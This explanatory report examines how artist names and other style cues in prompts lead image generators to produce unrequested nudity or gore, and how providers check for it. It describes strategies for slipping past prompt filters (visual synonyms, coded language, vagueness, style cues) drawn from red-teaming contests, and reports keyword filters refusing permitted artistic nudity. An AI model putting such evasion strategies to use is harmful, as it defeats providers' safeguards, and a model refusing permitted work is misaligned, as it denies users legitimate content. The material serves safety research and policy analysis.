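# Artist names and style cues as indirect routes to prohibited images and text

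## How an image generator turns a prompt into a picture, and where it is checked

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Users often add a style cue, which is a reference to an artist, genre, movement or aesthetic, to set how the picture should look. The cue usually affects only the style, but sometimes it also adds nudity or gore that the prompt doesn't explicitly request. Most providers restrict such images, and a check on the prompt's wording can easily miss them.

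*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt from a user of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. The user asked for low-poly art (the faceted look of early 3D games) in the style of a nineteenth-century painter known for his female figures. The prompt did not mention bodies or nudity. Wu and colleagues ran it through three versions of the model and made ten pictures with each. Versions 1.5 (October 2022) and 2.1 (December 2022) produced nude women with none of the low-poly look. Version XL (July 2023) produced low-poly pictures in the painter's style, without nudity.

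Wu and colleagues picked this example at random from a pool of prompts for which an automatic safety checker had flagged at least half of version 1.5's pictures and fewer than half of XL's. It shows that the effect exists and that a later model could lose it, but because the pool was filtered this way, it doesn't show how common the effect was. All three versions have since been superseded.

### From captions to a picture

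Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures from the web, paired with their accompanying text. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) puts the main training set at over 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, taken from the public collection LAION-5B. The collection's creators labelled material that looked inappropriate but left it in, partly so that others could study it, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion models left it in as well. Captions of paintings often name the painter, so the model learns to associate the name with the painter's usual subjects as well as their palette and handling of paint.

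The model has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the picture. In the versions that Wu and colleagues tested, the encoder is a CLIP model, a network trained beforehand to match pictures with captions. A second network, with about 860 million adjustable values in versions 1.5 and 2.1 and 2.6 billion in XL, draws the picture in a compressed form to save computing. The third part, an autoencoder, converts between this form and full-sized pictures. No part labels one word as the subject and another as the style. If the model keeps the two apart, it learned to do so incidentally from the captions used in training.

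The generator draws the picture by diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to a picture and have the network estimate that noise, using the caption as a hint. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise. It estimates the noise, subtracts a small part of the estimate, and repeats until a clean picture remains, which takes around 50 steps in most setups, according to Schramowski and colleagues. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A prompt that yields a nude on one run may yield a clothed figure on the next, so a single picture is a poor test of a prompt. Researchers usually generate a batch and report what share breaks the rules.

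### Guidance

A plain diffusion model tends to follow its prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced what became the standard remedy. During training, developers drop the caption at random from some of the examples, so that one network learns to make predictions both with a caption and without. When it draws, it makes both predictions at every step, and the software combines them:

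guided prediction = unconditioned prediction + s × (conditioned prediction − unconditioned prediction)

The unconditioned prediction is the network's estimate when it has no prompt, and the conditioned prediction is its estimate when it has one. The number s is the guidance scale. As *Generative Models* (2026) sets out, at s = 0 the prompt has no influence, at s = 1 the result is the ordinary conditioned prediction, and above 1 the process also moves actively away from what the model would have drawn unprompted. Schramowski and colleagues give the usual range as anything above 0 and up to 20. (Ho and Salimans write the rule with a weight w equal to s − 1, so a setting of 0 in their notation is a setting of 1 here.)

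Suppose that for one value in the picture the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At s = 1 the guided prediction is 0.3. At s = 7 it is 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, far above the 0.3 predicted with the prompt.

The bracket in the formula contains everything that the prompt changes. If a painter's name shifts the prediction towards a certain brushwork and also, slightly, towards bare skin, the scale multiplies both shifts, so a faint association can become visible in the finished picture. Setting s = 7 does not make nudity seven times as likely, because each step builds on the one before and the effect on the picture is not proportional to s.

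Guidance probably has a second effect in the same direction. Ho and Salimans note that strengthening an older form of guidance improved an automatic score of picture quality but made the pictures less varied. If most of the training pictures associated with a name are nudes, less variety would plausibly mean fewer pictures of clothed figures. This is an inference from how the method works, and it would need to be measured for any given model.

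### Five points of intervention

A provider that wants to keep prohibited content out of the picture can act at five points:

- Training data: the developer can remove unwanted pictures before training, as Google does when it filters pornographic and violent material case by case, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.
- Prompt: the provider can inspect the request and refuse it, either with a word filter, which looks for words on a list, or with a model that reads the whole text.
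- Model: engineers can change a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style, which researchers call concept erasure.
- Sampling process: the software can steer the picture away from unwanted content while it forms, as Schramowski and colleagues do by adding a term to the guidance formula that pushes away from a written description of that content.
- Finished image: an output classifier, a model that inspects the completed picture, can withhold it before the user sees it.

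A measure at one of these points can leave another part of the system untouched. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered sexual material out of the drawing network's training pictures, but Schramowski and colleagues point out that the text encoder came already trained, on data that had not been through that filter. The encoder could still carry associations from that data. This may be one reason version 2.1 produced nudes in the low-poly case, but it cannot be the only one, because the drawing network must also have learned somewhere what a nude looks like.

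Concept erasure can also target a single part of the generator. The method in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) retrains the text encoder, using one prompt made up of words for nakedness and body parts. A change aimed at such words may not affect the images produced from a painter's name. The evaluation in *ForceForget* (2026) tests for this by including prompts that consist only of an artist's name.

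A company that hosts its own generator controls all five points. Once a developer releases a model for download, only the choices about training data and any changes to the model itself are built into the file, and whoever runs it can switch off the rest. Stable Diffusion came with an output classifier, which compares a numerical summary of the finished picture with stored summaries of unsafe concepts. Schramowski and colleagues gave the picture site Lexica prompts whose results they knew this classifier would withhold, and the site generated the images, apparently without any restriction.

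### Generators built on language models

The large commercial services have since moved away from the 2022 design. OpenAI's older generator, DALL·E, is a diffusion model, while 4o image generation is "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", according to an addendum to the GPT-4o system card (OpenAI, 2025). An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, as language models do when they write text.

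Google has also built image generators on language models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* states that Gemini 3 Pro Image is based on the language model Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* names Gemini 3 Flash as the basis of a second image model. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3 Pro Image*, describes the first of these as a "reasoning-driven engine". Google calls the family Nano Banana, and Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes it as "built on Gemini". Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that Google began moving its image editor to a newer model on November 16, 2026. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that its image tools are used to make 4 billion pictures a week.

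In some of these systems, a language model works on the prompt before drawing starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and use reasoning to plan a picture from a basic prompt. OpenAI also trained this mode to turn an unsafe request into a safe one and draw that instead.

This changes how a style cue works. In the older design, a painter's name went through the encoder and affected the picture directly, along with all its associations. A language model can also use information about the painter from its training data. If the painter mostly painted nudes, the model might describe the style only in terms of colours, light and composition, or it might correctly infer the usual subject and plan a nude.

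OpenAI's own test gives some idea of the rewriting's general effect. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the images broke its rules before any blocking. In thinking mode, where OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough failures to study, the share was 6.7% of 6,944 images. After blocking, the two modes were almost level, at 99.1% and 99.2% safe output, so the rewriting mostly changed where the system dealt with the problem. The prompts were deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

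The checks on the prompt have changed too. The April card mentions safety classifiers that act before a request reaches the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes policy checks by a language model at that step. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt, then examines the text, any uploaded pictures, and the finished image. This kind of check could in principle recognise what content a painter's name is likely to introduce, whereas a list of banned words can only catch a name that is on it. OpenAI reports its results by type of content, such as sexual or violent, and not by type of wording, so they don't show how often a style cue gets past the checks.

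Generators that understand prompts better can also produce more unsafe pictures. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two recent diffusion models, both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with five openly available generators built on language models. They switched off all external safeguards, gave each model 1,184 prompts chosen to produce unsafe images, and made ten pictures per prompt. The diffusion models produced a smaller share of unsafe pictures on all five prompt collections. On the collection of long, descriptive prompts, an average of 28% and 20% of the two diffusion models' pictures were unsafe, compared with 30% to 61% for the other generators.

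Much of that gap may come from diffusion models producing garbled pictures. Leng and colleagues tested seven models on 50 prompts with complicated wording. The two diffusion models returned garbled pictures 80% and 66% of the time, while none of the other five exceeded 4.5%. The automatic checker passed 99.4% of the garbled pictures as safe. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, the diffusion models returned garbled pictures about as often, which suggests that the complicated wording caused the problem rather than the offensive content.

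It is less clear how far this applies to artists' names. Those 50 prompts came from the message board 4chan, and Wu and colleagues found that explicit sexual words dominate the prompts from there. They also found that art-related wording is typical of two other collections, which supplied another 624 of the 1,184 prompts. The diffusion models scored lower on those as well, but a diffusion model can usually draw a short prompt containing a painter's name, so garbling is a weaker explanation for those lower scores.

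## What a style cue is, and how it differs from other indirect requests

A style cue refers to existing work so that the model will borrow its manner. The phrase "in the style of Goya" doesn't describe any colour or brushstroke, so the model has to supply those from what it associates with the name, and it may supply some of the painter's subjects too. This can cause harmless mistakes. *Promptify* (2023), a study of a tool that helps people write prompts, reports that a request for a chicken in Van Gogh's style could produce a self-portrait of Van Gogh instead.

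Style cues come in four main kinds:

- **Personal names** of painters, photographers, illustrators or film directors, and of writers when the output is text. How much subject matter a name carries depends on how varied the person's work was.
- **Historical movements and periods**, such as Impressionism or the Baroque. These cover many artists, so their associations are usually more mixed than those of a single name.
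- **Genres**, such as horror or film noir. Subject matter is part of what makes a genre. Someone who asks for a horror picture has asked for something frightening, though not necessarily for blood.
- **Internet aesthetics**, which are looks that spread and got their names online, many of them ending in "-core". Cottagecore, for example, idealises country life. An aesthetic of this kind usually combines clothes, objects and settings with a palette, so it mixes style and subject from the start.

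Style cues are similar to what Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, calls style modifiers. Oppenlaender spent three months in late 2021 making pictures with an early generator and following people who shared their prompts on Twitter, then sorted the wording into six types. Two of these are subject terms, which describe what the picture should show, and style modifiers, which describe how it should look. Oppenlaender counts materials and techniques, such as "oil on canvas", as style modifiers. They are not style cues as defined here because they name a property of the picture directly, without referring to a body of work, although a material can have associations too.

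### Other indirect wordings

An explicit request names the prohibited content in ordinary words. Several kinds of wording avoid doing that. What sets a style cue apart is that it has a legitimate meaning of its own and does its ordinary job even when it also brings unwanted content. One way to apply this test is to imagine the finished picture without the nudity or gore, and ask whether the phrase has still done something for the user. A painter's name has, because the picture keeps the painter's light and brushwork. The alternatives do worse on this test:

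- A euphemism stands in for the prohibited thing. If the model takes it literally, the user gets an irrelevant picture.
- Look-alike substitution describes something that would look like the prohibited thing, as when one red liquid stands for another. This is the hardest to separate from a style cue, since "wine" has a legitimate meaning and the model may well draw wine. But the prompt still spells out what the forbidden picture would show, using harmless names for the parts. A style cue leaves the contents open.
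- A misspelling meant to get a banned word past a filter has no meaning apart from the word it resembles.
- A nonsense string means nothing to a reader, although a model may respond to it.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, study another kind of indirect request, in which a description identifies something without naming it. They wrote more than 200 such descriptions of landmarks, foods, logos and other familiar things, and gave them to six image generators from 2022 and 2023. Depending on the generator, 82% to 89% of the pictures showed the intended thing. Each description has one right answer, like a riddle, whereas a user who asks for Goya's style usually wants only that style.

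Yang and colleagues call their descriptions "implicit prompts". The term is more useful if it covers any prompt whose text looks harmless but which leads to prohibited output, whether or not the user meant it to. This wider sense also better fits their own test of sexual and violent content, for which they searched the picture site Lexica for prompts under headings such as violence and removed those containing words from a list. That procedure doesn't ensure that the remaining prompts hint at anything.

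### Hard cases

The title of a work can be a style cue or a subject, depending on the prompt. If a user asks for a city street in the style of a named film, the title sets the look. If the user types only the title of a famous nude, the title specifies what the picture shows. The second prompt is still an implicit prompt because it contains no word for nakedness, but the title isn't a style cue.

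A fictional character is normally a subject, even if the name also implies a costume, a weapon or a revealing outfit. Some characters exist in only one drawing style, so their names affect the look as well. Whether such a name is a subject or a style cue depends on whether the user wants the character in the picture.

A publisher's name is a style cue if the publisher has a recognisable house style, as some comics publishers do. Website names are harder to classify. Oppenlaender found that people added the name of a portfolio site to get a more polished picture, and classed such phrases as "quality boosters", meaning terms that are supposed to improve the image in general. Because that is an ordinary use, a portfolio site's name is close enough to a style cue to treat as one. The name of a pornography site is not a style cue, because it contributes little besides sexual content and so works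 like a euphemism.

The hardest case to classify is an artist known for a single subject. One test is to pair the name with something unrelated, such as a teapot. The name is a style cue if people who know the artist's work would recognise the style in the resulting picture, and a subject term otherwise.

A particular model may fail the teapot test even when the artist passes it. This happens because of entanglement, where the model associates a style with certain content so closely that it fails to render one without the other. Oppenlaender describes a related problem in which early generators struggled to render a chosen subject in the easily recognised style of a painter who never titled his works. Oppenlaender attributes this to the missing titles, since the models learned from captions.

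In the low-poly example, the same painter's name produced nudity in two versions of Stable Diffusion and only the style in a third. It would be odd to call the name a style cue in one version and something else in the others, so the definition has to rest on how people use a phrase rather than on entanglement, which is a property of a model.

### "Spurious content" and "implicitly adversarial" prompts

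Developers noticed that innocuous prompts could produce prohibited content before anyone studied style cues in particular. OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 2 called such output "spurious content" when the prompt was neither explicit nor suggestive, and gave the example of a model that draws real guns when someone asks for toys. According to *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it had done only limited testing for spurious content.

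Quaye and colleagues ran a public contest to find such failures. They call prompts "implicitly adversarial" if they lead to unsafe images "for non-obvious reasons". They describe this as closely aligned with OpenAI's definition of spurious content, but their term covers more. Their examples include prompts in which a contestant deliberately used a harmless liquid to get something that looks like blood. Those prompts are suggestive, at least to a human reader, so the resulting images wouldn't count as spurious content. The word "adversarial" can also mislead, because the definition concerns the prompt's effect and does not require an adversary.

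Unlike the earlier contest's term, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) distinguishes between "visual synonyms", which it treats as harmless words used with the intent to get racy content, and unsolicited racy content, which comes from prompts that show no such intent. For example, a prompt for an ordinary picnic scene could occasionally produce a suggestive picture in an early version of DALL·E 3. A style cue can fall into either category. Naming a painter of nudes might reflect an intent to get racy content, or it might be innocent.

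### Seven strategies, and where style would fall

*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed classification of indirect prompts. By then the contest had collected 6,105 prompts over four rounds, 3,748 of them unique, and contestants had described the strategy behind each prompt. The researchers grouped these descriptions by theme into seven strategies. They then separated the strategies that people mostly use on purpose from those that could turn up in ordinary use.

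| Strategy | What the wording does | Typical use | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | Replaces a thing with something that looks like it | Mostly deliberate | Sometimes |
| Coded language | Uses a euphemism or indirect reference | Mostly deliberate | Sometimes |
| Vagueness | Leaves the model to fill in the details | Could be ordinary | Often |
| Negation | Asks for something to be absent, which models often overlook | Could be ordinary | Sometimes |
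| Geography | Names a country, city or region | Could be ordinary | Sometimes |
| Demography | Names a group of people | Could be ordinary | Rare |
| Double entendre | Uses a word with an innocent and an improper meaning | Could be ordinary | Rare |

Style is not among the seven, even though artists' names are prominent among the words that the 2024 analysis linked to sexual images. This may be because the researchers started building the scheme from contestants' accounts of their strategies, and someone who adds a painter's name out of habit has no strategy to report.

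Style cues partly fit several of the existing headings. A prompt with a style cue and little else is vague about its subject, but the cue itself can be very specific. A double entendre has two separate meanings, while a painter's name refers to one person whose work has both a style and a subject. A name counts as coded language if a community has adopted it as a code. In one such case from the 2024 paper, Quaye and colleagues list the professional name of an artist known for stylised homoerotic drawings as an example of harmless-looking text with a hidden cultural meaning. But someone could also use the name only to ask for the artist's distinctive way of drawing.

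Geography is probably the strategy that works most like a style cue. A user names a country for a good reason, and the model adds whatever its training pictures associate with that country. The researchers group geography with demography under prompts that expose a model's built-in biases. One important difference is that the stereotype a model attaches to a country is often unfair or false, whereas nudes may accurately reflect what a painter painted. Style would therefore make a reasonable eighth strategy, on the "could be ordinary" side of the table.

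The omission matters because Quaye and colleagues used the scheme to write new tests. They took 1,000 of the contest's prompts, split evenly between bias, hate, sexual content and violence, and had four language models rewrite each one using each strategy. They kept the most varied results, a total of 27,650 new prompts, and ran them on DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. These prompts mention 535 different places, compared with 58 in the originals. No step added variety in artists, genres or aesthetics, so the new prompts probably contain only the style cues that the original prompts and the rewriting models happened to supply.

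Three automatic checkers flagged 31%, 36% and 12% of the images from the new prompts as unsafe, compared with 41%, 15% and 18% for the original prompts. The comparison is uneven because contestants had picked out the original images as harmful, while the new images were whatever the generators produced. The averages also pool all seven strategies, so they don't show which wording is most likely to produce unsafe images.

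### Three users with the same prompt

Suppose three people type the same prompt, asking for a garden scene in the manner of a long-dead painter whose figures are mostly nude. The first likes the painter's colours, doesn't know the rest of the work, and is surprised when the figures come out nude. The second copied the name from a prompt that had produced good pictures, and doesn't mind whether the figures are nude. The third has learned that the name tends to bring nudity and chose it for that reason.

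A user could plausibly be surprised by the result of a style cue in their own prompt. The tool in *Promptify* used a language model to suggest styles, and some of the 14 participants said they didn't recognise the artists it offered. First prompts written with the tool averaged 34 words, compared with 9 in a standard interface, so much of the wording came from software. *Prompting AI Art* (2023) examined 375 prompts that participants wrote themselves. Few contained any style information, and some of that was included by accident. In DALL·E 3, GPT-4 expanded vague requests into detailed prompts before the system generated an image. In systems that work this way, the final prompt can contain wording the user never chose.

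There is also evidence for the indifferent user, since Oppenlaender found that people often added one popular illustrator's name to get a detailed, well-finished picture, with little interest in that illustrator's style. The contest shows that people can deliberately use harmless wording when they have a reason to, as the third user does. None of these studies measured how common each kind of user is.

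A check that sees only the prompt has to treat the three alike. For example, if 1,000 people send the same prompt and 50 of them want the nudity, the check can either refuse everyone, including the 950 who wanted something else, or accept everyone. A better model might estimate the 5% more accurately, but it still couldn't identify those 50 people. Only information from outside the prompt can do that, such as what the user said earlier or whether they keep asking for new versions until a nude appears.

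The contest's designers seem to have recognised this. In the original plan, described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Parrish, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), contestants had to declare whether a prompt was "subversive" or "benign" before they entered it, so the information about intent came from the contestant rather than the text.

Outsiders read the prompts differently from the people who wrote them. In the data that Quaye and colleagues published in 2024, contestants reported using coded language or symbols in 147 submissions. Five trained raters looked at each prompt together with its picture, and at least three of them saw coded language or symbols in 336. So in at least 189 submissions, most raters saw a code that the contestant hadn't reported. The size of the gap is uncertain, because some contestants may have under-reported their use of codes and one person supplied more than a third of the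 submissions. The gap is still a reason not to treat a reader's impression of a writer's intent as fact.

A safety model that reasons about intent, like the one OpenAI described in September 2026, can't infer a motive from text that gives no sign of it. The motive matters less when a system checks the finished picture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives separate results for prompt checks and image checks on its deliberately hard prompts. In the ordinary mode, the prompt check caught 77.2% of the images that broke the rules, the image check caught 87.3%, and together they caught 96.1%. In thinking mode, the prompt check caught only 47.8% and the image check 76.9%. A prompt check might do worse on a painter's name than on a more obviously suspicious request.

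It makes sense to decide separately whether to withhold an image and whether to suspend the user's account. A provider can withhold a prohibited image without judging why it appeared. Suspending an account treats the user as responsible, and one prompt with a style cue is weak evidence for that. OpenAI already looks for ongoing patterns of misuse before it suspends accounts over biological risks, and the same approach would suit style cues.

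Yang and colleagues suggest another option, which is to ask users what they mean when a harmless-looking prompt seems likely to produce unsafe content. The surprised user would probably welcome the question. The third user can lie, but if any user answers that the figures should be clothed, the system can add that instruction to the prompt.

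## When an image in an artistic style counts as prohibited

Whether a painted nude counts as prohibited depends on whose rules one uses. A country's laws may allow a picture that a provider's policy forbids, and a service's automatic checks may block a picture that the provider's policy allows. Unrequested nudity or gore is always a fault, but it is prohibited output only if the law or the provider's policy forbids it.

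### What providers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, prohibit using the company's services for sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, or anything that sexualises someone under 18. They also prohibit using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could mislead others about what is real. They contain no general ban on pictures of nudity or gore, and no exception for art.

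OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains the more specific rule. It prohibits erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, and extreme gore in text, sound or pictures, except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". It also gives education and medicine as examples of such contexts. Because the rule is about erotica, a nude that isn't erotic may not need the exception.

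OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. That judgement is about the document as a whole, so the wording on erotica and gore may still have changed.

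OpenAI's rules on nudity used to be stricter. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) compared the published rules of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe from June and July 2024. All five companies prohibited explicit nudity, violence and "shocking" content, but only OpenAI and Midjourney also prohibited non-explicit nudity. Even a non-explicit painted nude therefore broke OpenAI's rules in 2024. The 2026 policies contain no such ban.

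OpenAI had already signalled the change. The US magazine Reason (2024) quotes OpenAI's Joanne Jang as saying that nudity is important in some creative work and that the company would explore allowing it "in an age-appropriate context". Jang ruled out deepfakes, fabricated pictures of real people. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI was still exploring how to allow erotica and gore for adults, and still ruled out sexual deepfakes.

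None of these documents specifies exactly what the service will draw. The usage policies set terms for users, the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and the automatic checks have separate thresholds. A user can follow every rule and still get a refusal, which is one reason OpenAI offers an appeal. OpenAI also forbids users to circumvent its safeguards, so someone who uses a painter's name to get around a check may break the rules even if the resulting picture would have been acceptable. Some restrictions on style cues have little to do with nudity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, the company still blocked artists' names in 2025 but allowed the styles of studios, to leave room for fan art.

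OpenAI reminds users that its rules don't replace legal requirements, and those rules can be stricter or looser than the law. A provider can refuse to make a lawful picture, for example. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home avoids a provider's checks but still has to obey any laws their country has on sexual images of children or of adults who didn't consent. An exception for art in a company's policy gives that person no legal protection.

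### The museum argument

One argument for allowing these images is that museums already show them. It has four steps:

1. Museums show paintings of naked and mutilated bodies, and most visitors accept this.
2. Visitors accept it because the paintings are art, and the museum itself has little to do with it.
3. A generated picture in the same style is art in the same sense.
4. If a picture is acceptable to show, it is acceptable to generate.

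The fact about museums is hard to dispute. The rest of the argument has more problems.

Whether a picture is acceptable depends partly on who sees it. People choose to visit a museum, the staff can put a warning outside a room, and young children usually come with an adult. An image generator may have no information about who is typing. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old have different requirements, so they offered their safety method in four strengths. The weakest may suppress nudity in clearly pornographic pictures but leave it in oil paintings. They thought an adult artist might find this acceptable, but it would be a problem for a child. Not knowing who the user is gives a good reason for age checks and cautious defaults, but a weaker reason to refuse adults.

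Museums also supply context, such as a label giving the date of the painting, the name of the saint and the reason for the wounds. A generated picture has no label, and anyone can post it elsewhere within seconds. But photographs of famous paintings also circulate without their labels. Riccio and colleagues report that all their test prompts returned thousands of results on Google's image search, where users can switch off the filter for explicit pictures. The researchers still see a difference, because a search engine finds pictures that other people made and posted, while a generator makes new ones. It seems fair to hold a company more responsible for pictures its own system makes than for pictures it finds.

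The comparison with art gets weaker as the picture gets more realistic. A user can ask for a photorealistic nude with a painter's lighting and poses, and viewers may mistake it for a photograph of a real person. Visible brushwork prevents that mistake, but it may not make a picture of an injury much less upsetting.

The most serious objection concerns real people's likenesses. The woman who posed for a Renaissance nude is long dead, but a generator can put a living person's face on the same body, and an oil-painting style would do little to reduce that person's humiliation. OpenAI's general rule on likeness covers only uses that could confuse people about authenticity, so it might not cover an obvious painting, but its ban on non-consensual intimate content has no such limit.

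If these objections are right, the museum argument shows only that a service may make nude or violent pictures that look like paintings, show no identifiable person, don't sexualise a child, and go to adults who asked for them. If a style cue adds nudity that the user didn't request, the picture fails the last condition, even if it would be unobjectionable in a museum.

### A Venus, a martyr and a surreal body

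A reclining Venus in the style of a Renaissance painter meets the conditions above if an adult asked for it and the figure resembles nobody in particular. It would have broken OpenAI's 2024 rules, which covered non-explicit nudity. Under the October 2025 rule it is probably acceptable, either because it isn't erotica or because the context is artistic. The case for allowing it is much weaker if the model shows the same pose as a photograph of a modern woman in a hotel room.

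Painted martyrdoms are harder to classify because they vary in how graphic they are. Paintings of Saint Sebastian often show a few arrows and very little blood, which hardly counts as extreme gore. Saint Bartholomew was flayed alive, and a detailed picture of that would need the exception for art or history. The exception fits well if the user asks for the saint. It fits less well if the user names only a painter of martyrdoms and the image shows similar wounds on someone cooking dinner, because the image then uses the painter's style without depicting a martyrdom.

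The Model Spec's rule on erotica and gore doesn't settle whether a painter's name is enough to create an artistic context. If it is, anyone can claim the exception by adding a name, but requiring more would make illustrators with a good reason for what they want explain themselves every time. OpenAI is cautious about references elsewhere in the Model Spec, where a model may translate or edit sensitive material that a user pastes in but may not use a title to retrieve such material. That provision is about existing works, so it's only a loose guide to new pictures in an old style.

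A picture of a surreal body, with melting limbs and a drawer in place of a chest, may contain no blood and nothing erotic, so the October 2025 rule wouldn't cover it. In 2024 all five companies had bans on "shocking" content, which might have covered it. Riccio and colleagues criticise that category because what people find shocking depends on their culture and experience. Some viewers would find this picture more disturbing than the Venus, but it's hard to name the harm that a ban would prevent.

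### How researchers turn the question into a number

Researchers who test thousands of pictures can't discuss each one individually. They usually run an automatic classifier and report the share of pictures it flags. That share depends on what the classifier counts as prohibited, so two studies can report different rates for the same generator.

Schramowski and colleagues used NudeNet, a nudity classifier, to find sexually explicit pictures, but counted only those with exposed genitals. This narrow standard gives odd results for art. An accurate picture of Michelangelo's *David* would count as sexually explicit because his genitals are exposed, but an accurate picture of a painted Venus who covers hers with a hand, as many do, would not. A researcher who also counted bare breasts would find a higher rate of explicit images in the same set of pictures.

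The Q16 classifier covers a much wider range of inappropriate content, including violence. Schramowski and colleagues counted a picture as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. They defined inappropriate content to include anything that might be offensive or "otherwise cause anxiety" when viewed. Many surrealist paintings and most paintings of martyrdoms would meet this definition, which does not depend on whether a provider prohibits the picture.

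They also warned that Q16 flags some harmless pictures. To estimate how often this happens, they used pictures made with the strongest setting of their safety method. The classifiers still flagged 9% of these, and the researchers assumed that most of those were harmless, so they put the overall false positive rate (the share of harmless pictures wrongly flagged) at roughly 9%. The rate was 6% for prompts in their sexual category, 13% for shocking content and 14% for violence, so the problem may be worse for gore than for nudity. The true rates are lower if some of the flagged pictures really were inappropriate.

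An error rate of this size can change a result considerably. Suppose a classifier catches every inappropriate picture. The share it flags is then

flagged share = t + f × (1 − t)

where t is the true share of inappropriate pictures and f is the false positive rate. Schramowski and colleagues reported that the classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safety measures. With f at 9%, the true share would be about 33%, which doesn't alter the overall impression much. But consider a better-behaved generator that makes 20 inappropriate pictures in 1,000. The classifier would flag those 20 and about 88 of the 980 harmless ones. The study would report a rate of nearly 11% when the true rate is 2%, and about four in five of the flags would be wrong. A classifier that was adequate for a 2022 model can therefore be too crude for a newer one.

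The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion has a different weakness. It can only recognise images that resemble one of its stored concepts. If those concepts were all sexual, for example, any amount of gore could get through. Researchers who use the checker to measure prohibited output will miss the same images, so a low rate of flagged images may only mean that the stored concepts don't cover the problem.

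The choice of classifier can greatly affect how many images are flagged. In the 2025 analysis of the Adversarial Nibbler contest, the strictest of the three classifiers flagged three times as many of the new images as the most lenient. Flag rates are therefore more useful for comparing generators tested with the same classifier than for estimating how many pictures break a provider's rules. Even that comparison can be misleading if one generator makes more painterly pictures than another and the classifier handles paintings differently from photographs. Having people who know the relevant policy label a sample by hand would help with both problems.

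### Evidence of over-blocking

Over-blocking happens when a service withholds content that its rules allow. The best evidence comes from the same 2024 study that compared the five companies' rules. Riccio and colleagues wrote 161 prompts on subjects that attract social stigma, such as illness, childbirth, sex work and artistic nudity. They tried each prompt on Midjourney, three Stability AI models, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which they reached through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. The services censored 24.17% of the 805 attempts.

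Thirty of the prompts dealt with artistic nudity, ranging from famous Western paintings to Indian sculpture and Australian rock art. All five models refused every prompt containing the word "nude" or a word derived from it, including requests for a reworking of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and for a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. DALL·E 3 was the strictest, applying some form of moderation to 83% of the artistic nudity prompts. Prompts without the word were more likely to produce nude figures on the Stability AI models and Midjourney, and the researchers concluded that the prompt checks probably relied on keywords.

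The refusals were inconsistent in other areas too. Every model except Midjourney refused to draw either a breastfeeding baby or a pole dancer, but all five drew a mafia boss.

These results don't measure the rate of over-blocking, because the researchers chose subjects that they expected to cause trouble. The 24% figure is probably much higher than an ordinary user would experience. Some of the refusals also followed the published rules. Midjourney prohibited non-explicit nudity and Stability AI did not, so refusing such an image was consistent with Midjourney's policy but went beyond Stability AI's. DALL·E 3 is harder to classify because OpenAI's rules covered non-explicit nudity, while Microsoft's, which governed the site in question, mentioned only explicit nudity.

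The researchers didn't repeat the prompts to see how much the results varied by chance, and they counted milder outcomes as moderation, including a request for a more specific prompt and a batch with fewer than the usual four pictures. These limits don't easily explain the museum result, because a museum scene with a sculpture isn't explicit under any ordinary reading. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the refusals are evidence about keyword checks of that time. OpenAI's newer services check prompts with language models, which should be better at telling a sculpture from a naked person.

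OpenAI had already found a similar problem in its training data, where broad filters for sexual and violent images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. For DALL·E 3 in 2023, it loosened those filters and added narrower ones for graphic material. It expected the change to reduce the model's bias against generating images of women.

In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Groote and Riccio (2026) watched ten artists and other creative workers use Stable Diffusion 3 through a third-party website. Each participant picked a subject they expected the model to misrepresent, stereotype or censor, described the picture they had in mind, generated up to ten images while thinking aloud, and then gave an interview.

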